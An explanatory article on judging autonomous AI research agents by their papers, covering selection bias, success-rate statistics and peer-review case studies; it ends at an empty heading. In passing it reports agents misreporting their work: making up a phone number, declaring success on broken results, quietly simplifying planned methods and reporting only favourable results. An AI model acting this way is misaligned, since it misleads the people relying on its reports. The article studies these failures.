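# Judging autonomous research agents by the papers they produce

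## Research agents and why whole papers are used to judge them

An end-to-end research agent is an AI system that turns a topic or question into a research paper. It reads the literature, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper itself. Most of these agents work in machine learning or data analysis, where experiments run on a computer. An early example is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

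How well these systems work matters beyond academic publishing because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI agents will take over AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next one faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that leading developers assume the same. Anthropic published a post titled "When AI Builds Itself" in June 2026, and a month later OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless considered the evidence on open-ended research questions thin. Much of it consists of papers that agents wrote.

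### The four stages

A typical question for a research agent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is how the length of learning-rate warmup affects the training of a language model. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers, and warmup is an opening period in which that rate rises gradually to its full value. To see what the work involves, suppose an agent takes up a modest version of this question with one graphics processor and a few days.

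In the literature review, the agent searches for earlier work on warmup and finds the settings researchers normally use. It passes on a summary of what they know and what remains open. For example, the published comparisons might cover large models but not small ones.

During ideation, the agent turns that gap into a claim that an experiment could refute, for instance that small models train as well with a very short warmup as with a long one. The agent must also decide which models and data to use, how often to repeat each comparison, and what result would count against the claim. It then passes the claim and the plan to the next stage.

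During the experimentation stage, the agent writes the training code, runs the comparisons, fixes what breaks and analyses the numbers. This stage produces results, the code behind them and a conclusion about the claim. In the writing stage, the agent turns all of this into a paper with tables, figures, citations and a statement of limitations.

Papers differ in how they divide the research process. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, use seven stages and require a document or a set of files from each. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses six, and in the last the agent checks its own report. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, use eight, which extend to peer review, revision and making posters and slides. All three include reading, ideas, experiments and writing. The order can also vary. The AI Scientist proposes ideas first, then searches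 the literature and discards any that are too similar to existing work.

Some well-known systems automate only part of the research process. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes two of them. Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research repeatedly edits one training script, so it automates only the experiments. Research Agent stops after designing an experiment.

Each stage builds on the one before, so a mistake in one can undermine those that follow. If the agent's literature review misses a paper that already settled the warmup question, even a flawless experiment will produce a redundant result. If a bug in the code switches warmup off, the conclusion will be unsupported, however clear the prose is. Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow in later stages when a system produces plausible text without keeping track of the evidence behind it.

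### Model, scaffold, run and artifacts

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop, so that it can run a program, read the output and choose the next step.

The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five scaffolds on a task they derived from a published neuroscience paper, and average overall scores ranged from 21.4 to 45.0 out of 100. Codex, a general-purpose coding scaffold with no research-specific parts, scored highest. The lowest-scoring system had its own elaborate research workflow, and failed because of a missing software import in one run and a misidentified dataset in the other. The ranking is weak evidence because it rests on one task and two runs per system, but the spread shows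 why a verdict on a paper applies to the model and scaffold together, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) also argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They add that a reported limit applies to the model of that date, and that little can be inferred from it about that model's successors.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent, whether or not it produces a usable paper. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a run begins with a query and a fresh computing environment and ends when the agent commits a final report or exhausts its budget. Budgets vary widely. Kong and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $15 per paper for The AI Scientist, while Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and $3,000 in language model credits, plus further credits for experiments.

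Besides the paper, a run produces artifacts: code, data, result files and logs of the agent's actions. For the warmup project, these would include the training script, the measurements from every comparison and the record of failed attempts. A judge can use these artifacts to check whether the table in the paper matches the experiments, but outsiders often get only some of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 runnable systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the execution traces or seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

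### Why separate scores have not sufficed

As of 2026, there are tests for single stages of research, and some suites span several stages. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for literature synthesis, research ideas, executable experiments and scientific writing. The field lacks a generally accepted set of tests that covers all the stages and whose scores predict the quality of a complete piece of research. Adding up stage scores does not fill that gap. For example, AstaBench combines 11 benchmarks, from literature search to end-to-end discovery, but Zhang and colleagues note that its total score does not describe a single connected project.

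Research ideas are hard to judge partly because they have no answer key. The warmup project, for example, could have started from dozens of reasonable ideas. One method gives an agent the background reading of a published paper and scores how closely its idea matches the published one. This rewards recovering a known idea and may give a better one a lower score. Expert ratings avoid that problem, but experts give them before anyone has tried the idea. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a large study in which raters found AI-generated ideas more novel than those of experts, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

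Literature reviews raise the same problem, since two competent reviewers can choose different papers and arrange them differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which AI systems built tables comparing papers. The AI-generated columns that were missing from the human-made reference table were not significantly less useful, so scoring the tables by how well they matched the reference would have penalised good work.

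Stage tests also tend to supply clean inputs. A test of experimentation may give the agent a well-formed hypothesis and a sensible plan, which it would have to produce itself in a real run. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of clean inputs by running three general-purpose agents on the same project both end to end, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier output, and stage by stage, with inputs the researchers had prepared from the published paper. Clean inputs raised the overall scores by 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points out of 100. In the experimental stage alone, the gains were 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points. The comparison covers one project and two runs per agent in each mode, and AI judges did the scoring, but overall scores rose in every run under both judges. A high score on a stage test may therefore reflect how well an agent works when someone else has prepared good inputs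 for it.

Many research tasks have no fixed metric either. A program can easily score an agent on lowering a model's error rate, but it is harder to score the agent's decision that warmup is worth studying, or its conclusion that a planned comparison would settle nothing. Kirgis and colleagues object that fixed-metric tests leave out choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would answer a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and the work should start over.

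A finished paper seems to avoid these problems. Reviewers can judge an unexpected idea on its merits, the agent has to work from its own earlier output, and nobody needs to fix a metric in advance. Conferences also already have a procedure for judging papers. Developers still often mix methods. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares systems on the experiment stage, because most rivals cannot reliably complete a paper without human supervision, then adds scores for whole papers on 10 topics and a case study of one topic. Some benchmarks for whole projects also amount to grading a document. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) sets 40 tasks across 10 scientific fields and mainly scores the final report. It also acknowledges that judging truly new conclusions requires a more reliable method than rubrics written around existing papers.

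### The paper as a proxy

Evaluators who judge an agent by its papers use the quality of those papers as a proxy for research ability. Most measurement of AI works this way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters* that nobody can measure an abstract quality such as intelligence directly, so researchers turn it into tasks and scores. The value of those scores depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what people say it captures. A spelling test, for example, has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but very little as a measure of literary talent.

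Psychologists have long had ways to check this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two of them from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Convergent validity means that scores from different tests of the same ability should agree, and discriminant validity means that scores from tests of different abilities should agree less.

General AI benchmarks do not easily pass these checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the capability benchmarks, rankings from tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability. So a benchmark with "ideation" in its name may not isolate ideation. The study covered general capability and safety tests, so its result is only a reason to check research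 benchmarks for the same problem.

Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts, advise researchers to measure the components of a complex ability separately. A whole paper combines the results of all four stages. It may also reflect a person's choice of which draft to submit, or luck in how an experiment turned out. A reviewer might reject the warmup paper because its question is dull, even though its experiments are flawless, or praise its clear argument without being able to tell that the code never switched warmup on. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* cites evidence that judges detect several serious faults far better from logs and code than from the final paper alone. These faults include data leakage, where test material gets into the training data, and the selection of favourable results after the fact.

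### Open-world evaluation

A more general case for studying a few large pieces of work comes from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long, realistic task, and researchers study a small number of attempts closely. Kapoor and colleagues look for five features, none of them decisive on its own:

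- a real setting with live users or services
- a task that would take a person days or weeks
- very few tasks
- human help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test
- a verdict that rests mainly on reading the logs

They argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, and because test questions leak into training data. They can be too low when a capable agent stumbles on a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. An evaluator who must run hundreds of tasks also cannot spend thousands of dollars on each, whereas a single well-funded attempt can show what agents are able to do before the ability becomes common, giving institutions time to prepare.

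Their own first trial had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000 and needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were. Analysis of the logs showed that it had also made up a phone number for Apple's review process, which nobody could have learned from seeing the app on sale.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that the method has considerable drawbacks. Other groups may be unable to reproduce a run exactly. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents, so the method cannot cleanly rank systems, and one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging a run takes time and expertise, and even a careful reader can miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

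A paper-level case study closely examines one or a few complete papers written by an agent. It applies this approach to research if the evaluator also studies how the agent produced the paper. Submitting a paper to a conference and reporting the decision doesn't meet that condition. Kirgis and colleagues came much closer with shadow evaluations, in which researchers graded an agent's work on the same questions as their own unpublished papers.

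### What a paper might be used to show

People draw very different conclusions from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues sort the claims that research evaluations can support into five levels, from surface plausibility up to a real scientific contribution. For a paper by a research agent, a similar list has six claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The agent can finish a paper. One complete manuscript is enough, provided that people did not do the work.
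2. The paper is sound. The experiments took place as described, the code does what the text says, and the conclusions follow from the results. A judge needs the artifacts to confirm this.
3. The paper is new and matters. Someone who knows the earlier work has to compare the paper with it and decide whether other researchers have reason to care.
4. The agent does this reliably. The evidence has to be a rate, which requires the denominator: the number of runs or submissions out of which the successes came.
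5. The agent has each skill. It can review literature, form ideas, run experiments and write, without one strong stage or a human helper making up for a weak one. This requires evidence about the stages themselves.
6. The agent could replace researchers. This calls for a comparison with people across their whole job, including the choice of problems and responsibility for errors.

The claims are ordered roughly by how much evidence each needs beyond the paper, and a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, an agent might reliably write sound papers that nobody needs, or produce only one important result in a hundred runs.

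A manuscript is especially poor evidence for the last claim. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their 2026 paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, caution that ability in the laboratory may not carry over to a particular use. They cite a randomized trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. Later tools may well do better, but only a study of people at work could establish that.

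Even among the weaker claims, one can be established without the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and physical science with no scientific ideas from people. Within weeks, the agents had produced a large body of notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They estimated that a full review would take them months, so they could say that the agents finish papers well before they could say how many are sound or new.

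## How the papers are chosen, and how much a few can show

When a conference accepts a paper by an AI agent, readers who want to judge the agent also need to know how many other papers it wrote and why the developers submitted this one. Suppose a team runs its agent 20 times on similar questions. Six runs crash, ten produce papers with obvious faults, and the team submits the best of the remaining four. If the reviewers accept it, the team can truthfully announce that its agent wrote an accepted paper, but someone who runs the same agent once should not expect the same result.

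### From runs to published papers

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Ko Fujimura distinguishes three decisions that people often make for an agent: setting the research area, choosing a question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. One sentence about the area can change what the agent studies. Early versions of Fujimura's instructions limited the agent to computer science, and it mostly studied subjects such as caches and document retrieval. A later version dropped the limit and suggested societal problems that could be studied with open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 questions the agent considered were about societal problems, and it went on to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a developer who can change the topic this easily can also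 steer the agent toward questions it handles well, such as those with public data and cheap experiments, and the papers then show how it performs on questions of that kind.

People may also choose among the agent's ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system that generated up to 15 ideas in each of three areas of machine learning. Language models cut the list to three ideas per area. Trehan and Chopra then asked researchers who had written the papers behind these ideas how good and feasible the ideas were, and settled on four. A paper produced this way reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the agent's.

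People often stop runs that are going badly. This saves money, but if the stopped runs aren't counted, the remaining papers show only how good the work is when a run goes well. An editor who then tones down an exaggerated claim improves the paper but hides a fault in the agent's judgement.

Finally, someone decides which papers to submit. The developers of The AI Scientist, for instance, picked the most promising outputs and submitted three papers, and a workshop accepted one of them.

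Agents can be selective too. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested two research agents for faults such as picking favourable datasets and reporting only positive results. So even if a developer publishes every paper an agent writes, those papers may leave out some of the agent's results.

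### The arithmetic of a few successes

Suppose each paper an agent submits has a 10% chance of acceptance, independent of the others. The chance that 20 submissions all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 88%. In general, if each submission has a chance *p*, the probability of at least one acceptance in *n* submissions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with only a 1% chance per paper would have about a 50% chance of at least one acceptance after 69 submissions.

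The same formula applies to drafts that a team never submits. If one draft in ten is good enough to publish and the team can recognise it, a team that chooses from ten drafts has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it did this for each of three submissions, it could report two acceptances out of three even though nine in ten of its agent's drafts were not good enough to publish.

Even when the developers report every attempt, a handful of attempts leaves the success rate very uncertain. A 95% exact interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For one success in three attempts, it runs from about 1% to about 91%. The lower end is the success rate *p* at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, found by solving 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of at most one success is 2.5%, found by solving (1 − *p*)³ +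 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025.

| Successes | Attempts | Compatible success rates (95% exact interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% to 84% |
| 1 | 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 1 | 4 | 1% to 81% |
| 3 | 4 | 19% to 99% |
| 5 | 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 33 | 100 | 24% to 43% |

The AI Scientist's one acceptance in three could therefore come from an agent that almost never succeeds or from one that nearly always does. Kirgis and colleagues ran two shadow evaluations, and two failures in two attempts would not rule out a success rate of 84%.

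Comparisons between agents based on so few papers are even less reliable. If two equally good agents each submitted four papers and had four acceptances between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three to one or wider about half the time.

A few papers can show that something is possible, and a single failed run can reveal a fault that the developers should fix. But the intervals in the table are valid only if the reported attempts are a fair sample. If a team tried 20 times and reported three, the interval for one in three does not describe its agent.

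### Three ways of reporting the denominator

Trehan and Chopra published their failures along with their success. Their system used one language model for planning and evaluation, and a coding agent, Claude Code, for the experiments and most of the writing. Of the four ideas, one failed during the experiments and two failed during evaluation of the system's results. The fourth became a paper on the weaknesses of a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems, accepted the paper.

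Even in this small record, the success rate depends on what is counted. The team had one success in four ideas, but one in six runs, because Trehan and Chopra list two runs each for two of the ideas. (Elsewhere they describe a single implementation run per idea.) The rate could be as low as one in 45 if every idea the system first generated is counted. The four ideas had already passed a screening by experts, so one in four would probably be too optimistic for an agent that had to choose its own.

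The failed attempts also revealed problems that a reader of the accepted paper could not have seen. Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure:

- **Falling back on training data.** The agent kept returning to outdated software and commands, even when its instructions told it to look up the current ones.
- **Implementation drift.** When a method proved slow or difficult, the agent replaced it with a simpler one. In one project it gave up the planned search method after completing 1% of the training steps.
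- **Loss of context.** During long tasks the agent forgot earlier decisions and made up its own settings instead of checking the plan.
- **Overexcitement.** The agent announced success when the results were plainly broken. One apparent success had an error of exactly zero because the experiment was using a placeholder signal.
- **Too little knowledge of the field.** The agent went ahead with a comparison although the baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat, performed 95% below its published level.
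- **Weak scientific taste.** The agent tested one idea with a single random seed, and planned another around fixed data although the method had to collect new data as it learned.

Trehan and Chopra noticed these patterns informally and did not measure them. They warn that four ideas are too few to show how common each failure is. They also changed the system along the way without testing the changes separately, so they cannot say why one idea succeeded and three did not.

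Analemma, which developed a system called FARS, released the system's papers in bulk, including weak papers and negative results, together with the code and logs. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran in public for 417 hours and finished 166 papers on AI and machine learning. The cost was about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper; an earlier figure of $104,000 covered the first 100. People supplied nine starting topics and then left the projects alone, and 94 of the papers fell outside those topics.

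A release like this lets outsiders study an agent's ordinary output. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) analysed the first 103 FARS papers because only those were available while the system was still running. The papers weren't selected for quality, so the sample avoids the bias of hand-picking, but early papers may differ from later ones.

FARS still did some selection. Each research proposal had to pass an automatic quality check before the experiments began, although after repeated failures the system went ahead with its best draft. The system also avoided projects that needed human annotation or more than a fixed amount of computing. The 166 papers are the finished ones, and at least one is numbered FA0328, which suggests FARS started more projects than it finished.

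More selection followed the release. Volunteer reviewers chose which papers to read and left 26 unreviewed. Analemma submitted only three of the 166 to arXiv, a public server for research papers, after people had checked their facts, citations and artifacts. Reviewers had rated all three well above the FARS average, so a reader who first came across FARS on arXiv would overestimate its papers.

Enthusiastic readers can have the same effect. In *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, Lei Mao (2026) examined a FARS paper that claimed to speed up a step in running certain large language models, and that online promoters had presented as a breakthrough. Mao had an AI model examine the released code, and concluded that the whole speed-up came from defects in the baseline. One bad paper is little evidence about the other 165, but promoters had chosen this one to show how good FARS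 was.

Fujimura gave a general coding agent written instructions and reported every run in a series. After 13 development runs and a pilot, Fujimura froze the system and pre-registered the evaluation, which means publishing the plan and the counting rules in advance. The plan called for five more runs, which would all count whatever their results. Fujimura published five papers without filtering them. The agent chose all five questions, and two of the main results were negative or null.

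After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and drop the last planned run. The pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings, and the paper reports the change openly. But a run with a known result replaced one that might have failed, and pre-registration is meant to prevent this sort of choice. All five counted runs produced a finished paper. In so small a series, one failure among the five would have lowered the bottom of the interval for the completion rate from 48% to 28%.

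Trehan and Chopra show where attempts broke down, and FARS shows how much the quality of finished papers varies. Of the three records, Fujimura's series comes closest to showing what happens when someone starts the agent and accepts whatever it produces, but it covers only five runs on one kind of topic. The 13 development runs are rightly left out of the rate for those five, since the system was still changing, but they show how much human work went into the instructions.

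### Why a hundred papers are not a hundred independent tests

Papers from one agent tend to succeed or fail together because they share a model, a scaffold and often a topic. FARS, for example, gives all its projects the same software environment and library of worked examples, so a mistake in that library could spoil dozens of papers at once. The formulas above don't account for this, because they treat each paper as an independent draw.

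Fujimura's runs show that an agent can make very similar choices even when no run has access to another. In all five runs, the agent listed AlphaEarth, a collection of satellite data, among the technologies it might use, and four of the final papers used it. The last two papers also used the same inventory of American wetlands. During development, two successive runs with nearly the same instructions on topics produced seven matching pairs of candidate questions. According to Fujimura, this happened because the instructions asked for a recent technology, public outputs and a public way to check the answer, and only a few well-documented resources met all three conditions.

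Statisticians allow for this kind of overlap by calculating an effective sample size. If *n* papers fall into groups of *m* papers each, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the papers carry about as much information about the average success rate as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, 100 papers on five topics, 20 on each, with an assumed correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to 100 / 4.8, or about 21 independent papers. A success rate of one in three would then have an interval of roughly 15% to 57%, instead of the 24% to 43% it would have with 100 independent papers.

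Spreading the papers over more topics helps, and FARS covered 67. But Pal and Mueller found that its later papers kept building on established themes as well as moving into new ones, and that reviewers' criticisms recurred in clusters. The papers are also evidence only about FARS, however many it writes, so a claim about research agents in general needs a sample of agents.

### How much people helped

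Even a complete count of attempts doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. Autoscience Institute, a technology company, submitted four papers by its system Carl to an AI conference held in April 2025. The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written the papers, and accepted three. But Undark notes that the papers involved "varying levels of human input", so three out of four is a good record for Carl and the people who helped, taken together. To judge what Carl can do alone, a reader would need to know how much help each paper received, and in particular whether the rejected one received the least.

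Broad labels for autonomy can leave out important human contributions. Trehan and Chopra had to tell the conference how much of their accepted paper was the work of AI. They put the writing in the highest category, at least 95% AI, and described the human part as a final check and minor copy-editing. In their account of the system, they also say that a person and Claude Code edited the paper in two rounds, one to improve the flow and one to temper overoptimistic claims. A person also had to point out that some of the experimental output was degenerate. Such interventions may take little time and change few words, but they can determine whether a paper is sound.

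In September and October 2026, a dispute over a biological finding raised the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they come from viruses that infect bacteria. Their genes lie next to repeated DNA sequences, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind widely used gene-editing tools.

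According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. The search produced 3,500 reverse transcriptases and then a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed repeats beside an unusual gene and filed a report, and Anthropic's scientists analysed and tested the finding. They have not yet established what the system does.

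Anthropic's case that the agents worked autonomously rests largely on session transcripts. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues state that the transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. They contrast this with standard search software, which sorts sequences by features people specified in advance and misses anything else. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London who was not involved, told reporters that the agents were given a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Sudre called this a real shift from asking an AI system to analyse a given dataset.

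Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared drafts and findings with Claude. Mestre's first concern was that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

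Mestre later told reporters it was more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Mestre did not claim to be able to show that Anthropic had taken the work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors on Anthropic's paper were senior molecular biologists, so leading experts had guided the agents.

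Both sides may be partly right. People chose the enzyme family and gave the agents five examples, and within that search an agent may well have spotted the repeats on its own. The transcripts are good evidence about who noticed the pattern, but weaker evidence about who directed the search to where it could be found. The Irish Times notes that the scientists did not describe their exact prompts. With those prompts and a record of any earlier searches, outsiders could judge how much the experts' choices had narrowed the task. Mestre's unpublished work is relevant mainly to who found the enzymes first. It would count against Claude's independence only if information from it had reached the model or the people directing the search.

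Anthropic also described the finding as an early result from one of its first research programs. Even if Claude worked entirely alone, readers would also need the other programs' results to calculate a success rate.

### What a case study should disclose

Shah has proposed that journals and conferences check the logs and code behind AI-generated research. That would help reviewers judge a particular paper, but to learn about the agent, readers also need to know about the runs that produced no submission. A case study should therefore disclose:

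- **The runs.** How many runs the developers started, how many belonged to development, and when they stopped changing the system. The report should say whether it is counting ideas, runs, finished papers or submissions.
- **The failures.** What happened to each unsuccessful run, who stopped it and why. The logs of failed runs are as useful as those of successful ones.
- **The topic and the question.** Who set the research area, who chose the question, and the exact instructions and examples the agent received.
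- **The selection rule.** How the developers chose which papers to submit or publish, whether they fixed the rule before seeing any results, and any later departure from it.
- **The human help.** Every intervention after the start, including advice, repairs and edits, listed separately for each paper. The agent's unedited draft should accompany the final version.
- **The overlap.** Which model, scaffold, topics and data the papers have in common, so that readers can judge how many independent tests they amount to.
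- **The budget.** The time and money spent on all runs, including the failures. A price per finished paper otherwise understates the cost of getting a good one.

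## Judging by blind peer review

Most machine-learning conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. Several researchers in the field each score a submission for qualities such as soundness, clarity, significance and originality, recommend accepting or rejecting it, and say how confident they are. At a main conference, the authors can answer criticisms in a rebuttal. A more senior researcher then weighs the reviews in a meta-review, and the programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper. Conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings for preliminary work, which accept a larger share of submissions and often skip the rebuttal.

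Developers of research agents have practical reasons to use blind peer review. The reviewers are experts, and the developers neither choose them nor write the criteria. Papers by people go through the same process at the same time, so developers can easily compare the agents' papers with them. Reviewers who don't know which papers came from a machine also can't mark those papers down for it. Lu and colleagues suggest that blind review may be the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system. They liken it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers alone.

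### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

Lu and colleagues ran their trial at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The version of The AI Scientist they entered needs only a broad topic. After choosing an idea, it runs experiments in four stages: building a working prototype, tuning the settings, carrying out the main plan, and running ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see which matter.

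In each stage, the system writes several versions of the experiment and runs them in parallel. It marks versions that crash as faulty, then either repairs a faulty version or improves a promising one. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best version as the starting point for the next. Another model, which can read images, criticises the figures. The system then writes the paper and revises it several times. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

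People chose which ideas to pursue and which manuscripts to submit. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after the team asked for applications in areas such as agriculture and public health. The team chose three of these ideas, ran the full system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea, with no human edits to the code, results or text. In making these choices, the team looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the idea required, and correct formatting.

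Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. That supports their claim that the system did the work within each paper, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often the system writes a paper this good. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether it could produce one successful paper, and they left the success rate for later work. The filtering also involved checking the code, which workshop reviewers don't normally do.

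The three manuscripts were among 43 that the workshop reviewed. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated, without saying which, and let them decline to review such papers. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 means a weak accept and 7 an accept. That placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

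The workshop never formally accepted the successful paper. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three submissions because researchers had not settled whether AI-written papers belong in the scientific record, so the organisers held no meta-review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that a meta-review could in theory have ended in rejection, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

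The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance, at least one will get in 97% of the time, and two or more will get in 78% of the time. One acceptance in three is slightly worse than typical for this workshop, though three papers are far too few to show a real difference. Some tracks have even lower standards. Sakana AI describes another group's partly AI-written papers, which an ICLR track for very short papers accepted because it aims to be inclusive, even though reviewers on average recommended rejecting them.

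The workshop's theme may also have helped. Its organizers called it "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and asked for negative results. The successful paper reported that an extra penalty during training did not help a small neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, in tests on arithmetic expressions. At most venues, a paper about a failed method would be harder to publish. Sakana AI replies that it chose the workshop for its breadth, and that science needs places to publish failures. That need is a good reason to hold such a workshop, but success there gives little evidence that the agent can find a method that works.

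The team also reviewed the papers itself, and concluded that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. Its examination of the successful paper turned up faults that went well beyond style:

- About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The network may have seen many of the test problems before, which matters a great deal in a paper about handling new ones.
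- One figure showed a second type of network clearly beating the first, although the text claimed otherwise.
- A caption misinterpreted the error on held-out data.
- The paper credited a well-known type of network, the LSTM, to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors' 1997 paper.
- The method section could mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the representation of the input.

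Yamada and colleagues print two of the three workshop reviews, and neither mentions the overlap. The reviewer who gave the 7 summarised the method as a penalty on the network's internal memory, which is the misreading the team had feared, and reported being confident in the assessment. The other gave a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper. Both made sensible requests, such as a clearer motivation and tests on more tasks, but their reviews are weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

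### Zochi at ACL

A main conference is a harder test. In 2025 the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, the leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, or about one in five. The conference accepted another 1,392 papers for a second tier called Findings. According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, the paper received a meta-review score of 4, which put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

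Intology says that people supplied only the paper's general area (new methods of jailbreaking language models) and that Zochi chose the direction, developed and tested the method, and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted citations, and fixed minor errors. They also checked all the results and code in several rounds of internal review before submission, and wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers without Zochi.

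Intology nevertheless describes Zochi as having "independently" passed peer review. Zochi may have done the research independently, if the company's account is accurate, but people handled the rebuttal. At a main conference, a rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, and answering an expert's objections tests whether an author understands the work. People also did the checking that might have caught a mistake like the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's paper, so the acceptance reflects their work as well as Zochi's.

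ICLR workshops had also already reviewed and accepted a preliminary version of Zochi's paper. Intology says it submitted only this paper to ACL because it considered it valuable enough and did not want to burden reviewers. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't tell how many weaker papers Zochi wrote. The claims about who did what also come from Intology, which sells the system. Still, the paper met a much higher standard for acceptance than The AI Scientist's did, so it is better evidence that AI-led research could reach the standard of a leading conference in 2025.

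### A conference for AI authors

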